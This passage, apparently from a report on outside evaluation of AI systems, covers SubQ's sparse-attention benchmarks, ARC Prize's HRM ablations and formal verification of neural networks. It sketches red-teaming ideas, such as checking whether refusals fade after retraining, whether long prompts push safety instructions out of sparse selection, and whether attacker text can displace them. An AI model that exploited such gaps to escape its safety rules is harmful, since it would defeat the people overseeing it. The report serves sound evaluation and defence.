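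The reduction in operations follows from a setting the developer chose. Dividing the text length by the reduction gives about 16,700 tokens in every row, so SSA does as much work per token as dense attention would on a text of 16,700 tokens, however long the real text is. It saves nothing on shorter texts, and Ramirez and colleagues report that the two methods run equally fast near 16K tokens. Counting operations cannot show whether the setting lets the model use enough of the text. Ramirez and colleagues write that they picked a value they expected to be very safe and have not systematically tested how far they could lower it.

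Subquadratic's comparison with DeepSeek has a more serious problem. It lists the compute for DeepSeek's attention with its scorer beside the compute for SSA, which is 17 times lower at 1M tokens. But at every length, the SSA figures are identical to those Subquadratic gives elsewhere for DeepSeek's attention without its scorer. So the comparison seems to include selection in DeepSeek's figures but treat SSA's selection as taking no compute, or too little to show after rounding. A reader would want to see how much compute SSA's selection takes.

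Absolute counts also vary between documents. At 1M tokens, Appen counted 9.1 PFLOP (thousands of TFLOP) for dense attention, while Ramirez and colleagues give 252 for one layer. The claim still holds because the ratio of dense to sparse is nearly the same in both, but an evaluator should check what each count includes before comparing them.

### Why one fast layer is not a fast model

Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh call the 56-fold result an end-to-end speed-up, but Appen was timing one attention method against another. In Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), the company describes its 56-fold figure as the speed-up "on a single attention layer". A language model also spends time on parts that SSA leaves alone. If attention takes a share f of the original running time and becomes s times faster, then

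speed-up of the whole model = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With s = 56, the whole model runs about 2 times faster if attention originally took half the time, 8.6 times faster if it took 90%, and 36 times faster if it took 99%. Attention's share of the time grows with the length of the text, so the gain is largest for very long prompts. The test measured only the time to read the prompt, not the extra time to write the answer.

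### The accuracy figures

Appen also tested retrieval, because a fast method is little use if it skips the words that matter. On RULER, a public set of 13 long-text tasks, SubQ averaged 95.6% at 128K tokens. It was perfect at finding a single planted fact, but its score fell from 96% to 83% to 68% on three tasks with progressively more distracting keys. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh say all designs weaken on such tasks. That may be right, but Appen's brief doesn't include a dense model run under the same conditions, so readers can't tell whether SSA weakens faster.

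SubQ scored 86.2% on MRCR, in which a model must find eight items planted in a text of up to 1M tokens. In its May post, the company called this the clearest evidence that the model could really use a long text. By June, Ramirez and colleagues had come to think that MRCR was a poor guide. They report that versions of the model with the best MRCR scores often felt worse in use, and that pushing the score up sometimes made the model worse at tasks such as analysing contracts. Their doubts concern the benchmark itself, and Appen may have measured its client's score accurately.

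Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026), in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, describe Appen's second round, in June. The best-known result is 89.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Appen gave the model 1,055 problems and four attempts at each, and 89.7% is the share of problems that it solved at least once. This measure is called pass@4. A user who asks once cares about pass@1, the average success of a single attempt, which the published brief leaves out. The pass@4 result alone allows a wide range:

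- If the model solved each of those problems in only one of its four attempts, pass@1 would be 22%.
- If all the problems were equally hard and each attempt had an independent chance p, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.897, which makes p about 43%.
- If the model always either solved a problem every time or failed it every time, pass@1 would be 89.7%.

The true figure is probably closer to the top of the range, because contest problems vary widely in difficulty and a good model solves the easy ones nearly every time. The company compares its score with other models' pass@4 scores, which is fair. The Next Web left out the pass@4 label and reported the score as 89.7%, close to the scores of the best models.

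For red-teaming, however, best-of-four may be the more useful number. An attacker can try a harmful request many times and needs only one success, so pass@1 would understate the danger.

In the June test, Appen also planted a single fact in texts of 1M, 2M, 6M and 12M tokens. The success rate was 100% at 1M and 2M tokens and 98% at 6M and 12M. Appen ran 50 trials at each length, so 98% means 49 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to nearly 100%. According to Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, the 6M and 12M results came from a "nano" variant, but Subquadratic credited them to the Small model in its announcement.

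Few of these questions were held out in the strict sense. RULER and SWE-bench Verified (the source of the 81.8% coding score) are public, and a developer could have trained on them, on purpose or by accident. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani write that benchmarks like SWE-bench are easier to game, and they prefer LiveCodeBench because it keeps adding problems, which can be filtered by release date. Ramirez and colleagues call the 6M and 12M tests held-out, by which they mean that the texts are longer than any in training. These tests are a good check of whether the skill extends to new lengths, but they don't show whether the model had been trained on the same kind of question, and the training data did include artificial retrieval tasks.

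### What critics said, and what the company answered

The client hired Appen to run the tests, and a client can choose which benchmarks to commission. Appen signed a statement that it worked with full independence. The statement offers some protection against altered results, but not against a flattering choice of tests. The day after the launch, Exame reported a complaint that the published tests covered only tasks on which the design should do well.

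Another complaint was that few people could use the model. The Next Web reported that tens of thousands had joined a waiting list and only a handful had access. Subquadratic had already announced a broader check in May. *We're Partnering with LayerLens to Evaluate SubQ* (2026) promised that LayerLens, a benchmarking company, would run SubQ and every later release through the same tests it ran on other models. The results would be public and include question-by-question breakdowns and a report on the model's limitations. If carried out, this would be a clear improvement on one-off commissions, because Subquadratic would have less room to change the benchmarks between releases.

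Critics also suspected that SubQ was an adapted version of someone else's model, and the company has confirmed this. Ramirez and colleagues say they took an existing open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), replaced its dense attention with SSA, and trained it further. The Next Web calls this common practice but notes that it fits poorly with the claim to have reinvented language models. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Next Web that the company may well have built something useful, but that public evidence did not yet show it had solved the attention problem.

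That seems a fair reading of the evidence from May and June. Appen's work makes it quite likely that the timed code scales linearly to 1M tokens and that the model behind the interface is good. It does not show that SSA is the reason the model is good, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Training on long texts was the most consistent source of improvement in their experiments, and they never gave the same training to a model with a different architecture. The company says this training used roughly one trillion tokens.

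### What nobody reported about safety

Exame wrote that researchers had noticed the lack of broad tests of mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The June model card added graduate-level science questions and business tasks, but neither it nor Appen's two published briefs report any safety tests.

This omission matters more because SubQ was converted from another model, and users might assume it inherited that model's refusals along with its knowledge. Ramirez and colleagues report that some of their earlier versions got better at retrieval but worse at knowledge, because the new training displaced the old, and that they had to add further training to repair this. Refusals could fade in the same way, and nobody would notice without testing for it. An evaluator can do this by sending the same harmful requests to the original model and to SubQ and comparing the answers. The test requires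 only black-box access and the name of the original model, which Ramirez and colleagues describe only as an open-weight frontier model with a context of 262K tokens.

SSA may also have a weakness that dense models lack. A developer usually puts its safety instructions at the start of the prompt, which could be millions of tokens before the harmful request. If the selection step skips them, the model may behave as if it had never received them. An evaluator could adapt the planted-fact test by planting a rule instead and checking whether the model still obeys it at each length. A red team that had read the selection code could also search for text that the selection step would pick instead of the rule. Appen had the key code in May, so a secretive startup can clearly grant the access that such a test requires.

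### Since the later releases

In December 2026 Subquadratic released Savant, a model that accepts 4M tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, asked co-founder Alex Whedon why it did not offer the 12M tokens promised in May. Whedon said he wanted customers to get used to the smaller window first. The model is generally available, and the company is refining it with 20 design partners.

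General release now lets sceptics pay for access and run black-box tests, and it makes the missing check on the interface easy. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Savant starts its answer after 10.28 seconds on a 1M-token prompt and 45.00 seconds on a 4M-token one. The wait is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, which is close to what a linear design should give. The company took these measurements itself, but any customer can repeat them.

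Some outside opinions appear on Subquadratic's own website, which is a weak source for them. CRED, which runs a predictive-intelligence platform, says there that Savant matched leading models on financial filings at about a twentieth of the cost. This is consistent with the listed prices, as Subquadratic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $2.00. *SubQ Snap 1.2*, Subquadratic's page about a separate model that only picks from preset options, includes a score of 73 from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the same as two rivals. TypeSafe's Jev has 66 in the same list.

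Appen's results do not apply to Savant, which uses a newer version of SSA. Subquadratic's headline figure is now 575 times fewer operations per layer at 4M tokens, and its baseline has also changed. Its earlier chart put dense attention at 1,008 PFLOP for 2M tokens, which implies about 4,000 for 4M, but the new chart shows 1,157. The 64-fold and 575-fold figures are therefore not comparable and should not be quoted together as a sign of progress.

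### How ARC Prize tested Sapient's model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a model inspired by the way the brain works at several speeds. It has only 27 million parameters. A fast module L handles details and a slow module H handles planning, and each keeps a state, z_L and z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

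Here x is the puzzle, and f_L and f_H are the learned networks. After several cycles, the model produces its answer from z_H. A learned rule then determines whether the model stops or makes another full pass from the current state. ARC Prize calls this repetition the outer loop.

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, against 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. Posts about the result drew more than four million views on X.

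The ARC Prize Foundation says in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that this attention and the design's novelty led it to investigate. It first ran HRM on its semi-private tasks, which are not online. They are not fully private because the foundation also uses them to test commercial models on other companies' servers. HRM solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

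ARC Prize gives the claimed score as 41%, which makes the drop nine points. It considers a drop of this size normal, though on the high side, partly because nobody has matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty. With only 100 tasks, chance alone could also move the score by about nine points either way. If HRM had only been fitted to the public tasks, ARC Prize would have expected its score to fall to 10% or less. The result on the hidden set therefore broadly supported Sapient's claimed score.

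HRM learns from each task's example grids as part of the test, so ARC Prize had to train the model, not just query it. The run took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. If Sapient had kept its code secret, ARC Prize could have tested the model only by sending its hidden tasks to Sapient. Evaluators of an unpublished design that learns during use may also have to choose between sharing their hidden tasks with the developer and not running the test.

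### What the ablations found

ARC Prize found a slightly lower score and judged the model impressive for its size. It then ran a series of ablations, with retraining where necessary, led by Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's, without any tuning; equal when both made a single pass |
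| Used more or fewer fast and slow steps than the standard two of each | Score fell |
| Allowed two passes of the outer loop instead of one | Score rose by 13 points |
| Allowed eight passes instead of one | Score doubled |
| Replaced the learned stopping rule with a fixed 16 passes | Score changed by a few points |
| Trained with up to 16 passes, then allowed only one in the test | Score more than 15 points higher than with one pass in both |
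| Trained only on examples from the 400 tasks in the test, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Made 300 altered copies of each task (rotated, flipped or recoloured) instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss; even 30 copies came within 4% of the best score |

The outer loop, which the paper had documented less fully than the hierarchy, contributed a lot to the model's performance, mostly by changing how the model learned. The hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed little, and the comparison with a transformer may overstate even that contribution, since nobody tuned the transformer and HRM used more computation.

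HRM had trained on the example grids of the tasks it would face, though not on the answers. ARC Prize does not regard this as cheating, but it concludes from the experiment with the 400 tasks that most of the score came from memorising how to solve those particular tasks. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code number and cannot attempt one whose number was missing from its training. A comparison with o3-mini-high, which had no such restriction, is therefore not quite a comparison of reasoning ability.

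Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that replacing the code numbers would be a complex engineering job. They had tried giving the model the example grids directly and found that this worked well on larger datasets but much less well on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

The ablations cover only ARC puzzles. Wang and colleagues also reported nearly perfect results on hard Sudoku and large mazes, where the hierarchy may matter more. ARC Prize has published its code, so Sapient or anyone else can check.

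### Confirming a number and explaining it

| | Subquadratic and Appen | Sapient and ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The developer engaged the tester | The tester chose the model |
| The design | Secret, but Appen saw the key code | Public paper and code |
| Questions | Mostly public benchmarks | Hidden tasks, then public ones for the ablations |
| Could the tester retrain the model? | No | Yes |
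| Main result | Speed and accuracy figures | A lower score, and the reason for it |
| Safety tests | None in the published briefs | None |

Being uninvited helped ARC Prize because it could publish a finding that undercut Sapient's main idea without asking anyone's permission. Access to Sapient's code probably mattered more, since even a friendly tester could have used it to run the same ablations, and no tester could have run them with only an interface to HRM. ARC Prize's rules for testing systems like HRM require open-source code, so it would have had to turn down a design as secret as SSA.

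These two checks suggest a contract between the research group and the three-person company that combines both approaches. The company would invite the group, keep the design secret from the public, and let the group retrain the model with parts replaced. Appen's brief shows that a startup will share sensitive code with a tester it trusts, but to retrain the model, the group would also need the training code and data.

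### Why safety testing needs to know which part does the work

An ablation might show that the company's model refuses dangerous requests because of its training, not its architecture. Retraining the model on a customer's own data could then remove the refusals, and a customer who hadn't seen the ablation result might still believe the architecture guarantees them.

The same knowledge affects which safeguards will work. ARC Prize's results suggest that limiting a dangerous model to one pass through an outer loop like HRM's when it runs would achieve less than a regulator might expect, because a model trained with many passes keeps much of the benefit when it makes only one. Limiting passes during training would probably do more.

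An ablation also helps the company decide what to keep secret. Keeping only HRM's hierarchy secret would not have stopped most of the gain from spreading, because an ordinary transformer inside the same training process scores nearly as well. If the three founders withhold their design as an information hazard, an ablation can show whether they are withholding the right part.

Examining how a system works is sometimes reassuring. Anyone who looks at how HRM identifies puzzles can see that it can't attempt one missing from its training, which evaluators couldn't have learned from any score. This limits how someone could misuse the present version, at least until someone removes the restriction.

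Cost limits how much of this is practical. At about $150 a run, the research group could train 20 variants of a model like HRM for $3,000. Repeating a trillion tokens of training on a model like SubQ with a different kind of attention would cost far more, and few small developers would pay for it. A cheaper experiment is to make two versions of a much smaller open-weight model, one with the new attention and one with the old, give both the same short training, and run the safety tests on each. The result might not hold at full size, but it would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training, which testing only the finished model cannot do.

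## Formal verification, from aircraft collision-avoidance networks to a small developer's proofs

Appen and ARC Prize each tested a system on a limited set of questions, whereas a formal proof covers every input in its range. The best-known use of formal proof on neural networks involves a family of small networks that determine when an unmanned aircraft should turn.

These networks are a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for existing avionics, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University helped develop neural networks that do the same job in less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters.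 But distances and angles vary continuously, so there are always untested situations between the simulated ones.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of the networks. Two of the paper's five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had worked on the networks, so this was not third-party evaluation in the California report's sense. Their involvement probably helped, because they knew what the networks were supposed to do. Other teams have since repeated the checks.

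### The networks and their specification

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are clear of conflict (no need to turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

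Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 hidden units in six layers. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a function called ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A positive number passes through unchanged, and a negative one becomes 0.

A specification for such a network gives a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. For example, two of the properties cover an intruder directly ahead, and their condition is:

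for every input in the range, score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores

For any input in a given range, the network must never advise the aircraft to continue on its course. A verifier searches that range for a counterexample, an input that breaks this condition. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds.

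### Splitting a network into cases

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show why this is difficult:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval bounds, the method that takes the least computation, finds each unit's range separately and adds the ranges together. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It includes the case where both units equal 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

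The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the problem:

- If x ≥ 0, the second unit is 0 and the first is x, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x < 0, the first unit is 0 and the second is −x, so y = −x ≤ 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.8, the same split would have led to a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, and each combination of these states is a separate case. Within a case the network is a linear formula, which a computer can handle quickly, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. Ten units can give 1,024 cases, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

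Reluplex avoids checking most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, by treating the input and output of each ReLU unit as two separate variables that may be inconsistent at first. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it runs, and if they show that a unit's input must be positive, that unit is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

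### Ten properties and ten days of computing

The team checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar conditions: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
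| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice within one region | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

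Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The finished checks took about ten days of computing in total.

Reluplex's counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, a situation in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the paper says that retraining would address it. Retraining would also invalidate any proofs about that network's other properties.

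Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues consider that behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so if they have just advised a turn, they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. On this view, the specification was wrong. That may well be correct, but it is a judgement about aircraft that formal verification cannot settle, and it would be more convincing from people with no connection to the networks. If a specification fails and the three-person company wants to relax it, the research group should probably decide whether to do so and publish both versions.

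The team also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advice. They tested five points, with five neighbourhood sizes around each. For one point, they proved that the advice stayed the same within 0.025 of it, but found an input within 0.05 that changed the advice. Such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of that point. A guarantee for all inputs at once requires the verifier to handle two copies of the network together, which they could do only for small networks.

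All ten properties concern the advice. They do not rule out a collision between two aircraft, which also depends on the sensors, how the aircraft turns and what the intruder does.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Researchers now compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The ACAS Xu set now has 186 checks because the organisers apply the first four properties to all 45 networks. Three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. In 2017, property 1 alone took an average of more than two and a half hours per network.

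The table below gives the best result of any tool on some of the 2026 benchmarks. A tool settles a check by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Property to check | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties above | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within safe states | 12 of 12 |
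| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to the pixels do not change the label | 160 of 200 |

The organisers of the last benchmark had removed the easiest checks, so 80% understates what the tools can do on a typical image. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about as many as Pathway's puzzle model. Some of its 18 checks allow only one pixel to change.

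The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The road-image generators are large, but they have only five inputs, and each check restricts them to a small range. A language model's input can vary far more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

Transformers are also hard to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify tiny images with about 60% accuracy. Their designers kept them small and replaced a standard component because verification is so difficult. So there is no prospect at present of using these tools to prove much about a whole chatbot's answers.

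Training can make a network easier to verify, but usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six classifiers trained for this purpose. One labels 57% of ordinary images correctly, and the leading verifier could guarantee a correct label under small pixel changes for only 35%.

A new architecture adds another obstacle, because a verifier needs a rule for bounding each operation in the network. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, has rules for recurrent networks and transformers, but several others support only a short list of common operations. One benchmark in the competition comes from database software that uses one network to choose which of several others to run. The benchmark's designers found this switch too awkward to verify, so they trained a single larger network to replace them all. Subquadratic's attention method, which selects which words to read, might cause similar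 trouble. For an unpublished design, the developer would have to describe every operation to the research group, and someone might have to extend the verifier.

### Who does which part

Verification involves four jobs, which different people can do. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that promotes specification-based AI, proposes that users write the specification, a separate system supplies a solution and evidence that it meets the specification, and software that does not rely on machine learning checks the evidence.

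| Job | ACAS Xu | A sensible arrangement for an unpublished model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | Katz and colleagues | The research group, with the developer and people the system may affect | The property leaves out an important harm |
| Show that the mathematical model matches the running code | Only partly done | The research group, with access to the code | The proof is about a different system |
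| Find the proof | Reluplex | The developer, a contractor or an AI system | It takes too long, or no proof exists |
| Check the proof | At first Reluplex alone, later rival verifiers | The research group, with a small and widely used checker | The checker has a bug, or the proof rests on a hidden assumption |

Outside firms already do the second and third jobs for ordinary software. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a collaboration with the Ethereum Foundation on cryptographic code written in Rust. The firm's engineers translate the production code into Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and prove that it matches abstract mathematical specifications. This is the firm's own account, and it concerns conventional code with precise specifications, but the arrangement would suit a small developer that has code to verify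 and no experience with proofs.

### Why a checked proof needs no trust in its author

In Lean, a proof is a file in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the file if any step fails. An invalid proof will not pass, so the author can be a stranger, an AI system or someone with a financial interest in the result. The research group can run the check on its own machine. The group does have to trust the kernel, but the kernel is widely used and much smaller than the programs that search for proofs.

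This is a stronger position than most neural-network verifiers offer. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network, but when a verifier reports that none exists, the user usually has to trust the tool, and tools make mistakes. Although the 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, which its developer partly blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

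Vibecheck, which came second, is not on that list, although its two developers created it with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an evaluator can test a verifier on problems with known answers. Two of the competition's benchmarks include such problems, and one of these has hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

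A proof checker does not test whether the theorem is the right one to prove. If a developer defines "harmful" so that no action meets the definition, a proof that the system never takes a harmful action is valid but worthless. Few people would do this on purpose, but a definition that omits one of ten kinds of harm has the same defect on a smaller scale and is much harder to spot. A checker would also have accepted a correct proof about property 2 of ACAS Xu without indicating that the property was badly chosen.

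Lean lets an author declare a statement as an axiom, which the kernel then accepts without proof, and a single false axiom can make anything provable. An evaluator should therefore list every axiom that a theorem depends on. A small package on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, includes a script that does this. According to its documentation, the package does not support neural networks or transformers.

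### From the mathematical model to the running code

Proofs about neural networks usually treat their numbers as exact, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. A computer using standard double precision can get 0 because it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, but it gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. The result depends on the order of operations, which may differ between chips running the same network.

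Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic inside Reluplex as well, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them. The 2026 competition runs each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the network software, though Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on the implementation. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking for proof that the right advice wins by a clear margin, since small rounding errors could invalidate a proof that it wins by any amount.

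The model and the code can differ in ways other than rounding. The company might prove a property of last month's weights, or of a simplified network like the one that replaced the database switch. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. If the research group has the weights, it can compare the digital fingerprints of the file used in the proof and the file in service.

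Ammann also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, the three-person company could use one to prove that its network has a property while keeping the network secret. Ammann says adapting such methods to problems of this size needs more research, so for now it is probably easier for the company to show the research group the code.

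### SEVERANT, a small project built around proofs

SEVERANT is an AI system by a single developer, Evangale Jooste of Cape Town, who asked publicly for feedback on it in 2026, particularly on its formal verification. *SEVERANT*, Jooste's funding appeal from around April of that year, describes seven layers, the sixth of which holds a set of ethical rules and does not learn. Jooste plans to write these rules into memory that no software can change and use them to filter the training of every other layer. This is a reasonable aim, since retraining can remove learned refusals.

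Jooste reports 21 predicates verified in Lean 4. A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a given case. These fall into five groups:

- preservation of human life
- truth and non-deception
- protection of autonomy
- humility under uncertainty
- responsibility under constraint

The project reports a proof that the rules do not contradict one another, and a 22-step proof that the rules on human life take priority over the others. It also reports passing all 19 of its adversarial tests.

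If the proofs are as described, they would be useful, because a rulebook that contradicts itself is a bad foundation for a safety system, and people often overlook contradictions in rules they have written. But the proofs concern how the rules relate to one another, and don't show that the system can recognise a threat to human life. To apply a rule to a real request, some other component has to decide whether the rule's predicate is true of that request. That component presumably has to learn from examples, and if it mistakes a dangerous request for a harmless one, the system can follow every rule correctly and still do harm.

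Much of the system was still unbuilt. Jooste reported a working prototype called SEVERANT-0, but the second layer's knowledge base had 3.9 million of a planned 10 million entries, and training of that layer had not begun. A prototype of the third layer, for memory, was planned for the last quarter of the following year. The appeal describes the second layer's training as the first demonstration that the verified rules can shape learned weights at meaningful scale, so this central claim was still untested.

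A later appeal, Manifund's *SEVERANT*, is more cautious. It describes the architecture as fully specified but not yet trained. Several proofs about the safety layer are still open, no outsider has formally reviewed the work, and the developer wrote all 41 test scenarios and the predicates they test. The appeal says plainly that this is not independent red-teaming, and it asks for a qualified reviewer even more than for money.

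The later appeal no longer mentions Lean and says the predicates are now checked in SVL, a verification language that Jooste wrote for the purpose, with a compiler that passes more than 80 tests. This makes an evaluator's job harder. A reviewer who distrusted Jooste could rely on Lean's kernel, which many others have examined, but now has to trust a checker that Jooste also wrote, or examine it first. Translating the main theorems back into Lean might be the easiest way to make them credible.

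The later design also has two reasoning layers reach the safety verdict separately, so that an attacker who compromises only one cannot produce a false verdict. Outsiders could test this claim once the system runs. They should look especially for inputs that fool both layers at once, which seem likely to exist if the layers learn from similar data.

Locking the rules permanently would keep attackers from changing them, but it would also prevent corrections. This would worry me less if the rules were right the first time, but the ACAS Xu team had to reconsider one of only ten properties, and those concerned a much simpler subject.

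A research group could do a first review with few resources, because the developer offers the code and the specification for inspection. The group would rerun the proofs, list their axioms, and read the 21 definitions. The most informative step would probably be to ask, for each definition, which program decides whether it is true of a real input.

### Safeguarded AI and the problem of specifying harm

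The best-funded case for safety through proof comes from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Ammann, the programme's director, argues in her May 2026 thesis that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, but that AI could also write the proofs, which a small checker could confirm without anyone having to trust the AI. She cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, as evidence that proven software can withstand attackers. It held up under sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

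The programme began with a larger aim, set out in its first thesis in early 2024. It hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". According to the 2026 thesis, the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for proof. It also cancelled a planned funding round for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is backing eight projects with £22 million.

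The programme gave up on gatekeepers because of timing and politics, before anyone had tested the idea at scale, so this change does not show that gatekeepers cannot work. But it moves the effort away from the three-person company's problem. The new projects mostly aim to prove that software and hardware are secure, and proving something about an operating system does not prove it about the model that runs on it.

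The strongest objection to proof-based safety remains the lack of a specification for harm. Ammann suggests that a specification could set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. To use it, someone has to define the harmful outcomes, model how the world will respond to the system's actions, and choose the limit. This is feasible for simple control systems, because engineers can write down the physics and the unsafe states. It is much harder for a chatbot, because the same answer about a chemical may help a student or a poisoner, depending on facts outside the conversation.

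The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition shows what researchers can specify today. One of its two datasets concerns medical chatbots that might give harmful advice. The designers took sentences from the dataset and produced variants of each with the same meaning. A language model then turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

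Such a classifier could be useful as a filter in front of a larger chatbot. But the guarantee covers only boxes of numbers, and a patient may phrase the question in a way that falls outside all of them. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot behind the filter. Most of the difficulty of defining harmful advice now lies in choosing the sentences and labels.

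Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and that these reflect choices about acceptable risk which the people affected should help make. Part of her programme funds tools that help people write and audit specifications. This seems the right response, but it doesn't answer the objection for any system that has open-ended contact with people.

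For the three-person company, proof is probably more promising for the code around its model than for the model itself. The developer could specify precisely that the model's process cannot open a network connection or alter its own logs. Containing AI agents is also one aim of ARIA's new projects. Red-teamers would still have to look for harms that nobody had thought to specify, but a proof about the surrounding code would still hold after the model was retrained, as long as that code stayed the same.

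## How OpenMined and EleutherAI tested data that the evaluator could not see

Formal verification requires a description of every operation in a network, but some other checks require far less information. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and EleutherAI ran a demonstration in which an outside evaluator searched a language model's training data for biological-risk material without reading the data. EleutherAI had helped with RWKV as an outsider, but here it was in the developer's position and held the data.

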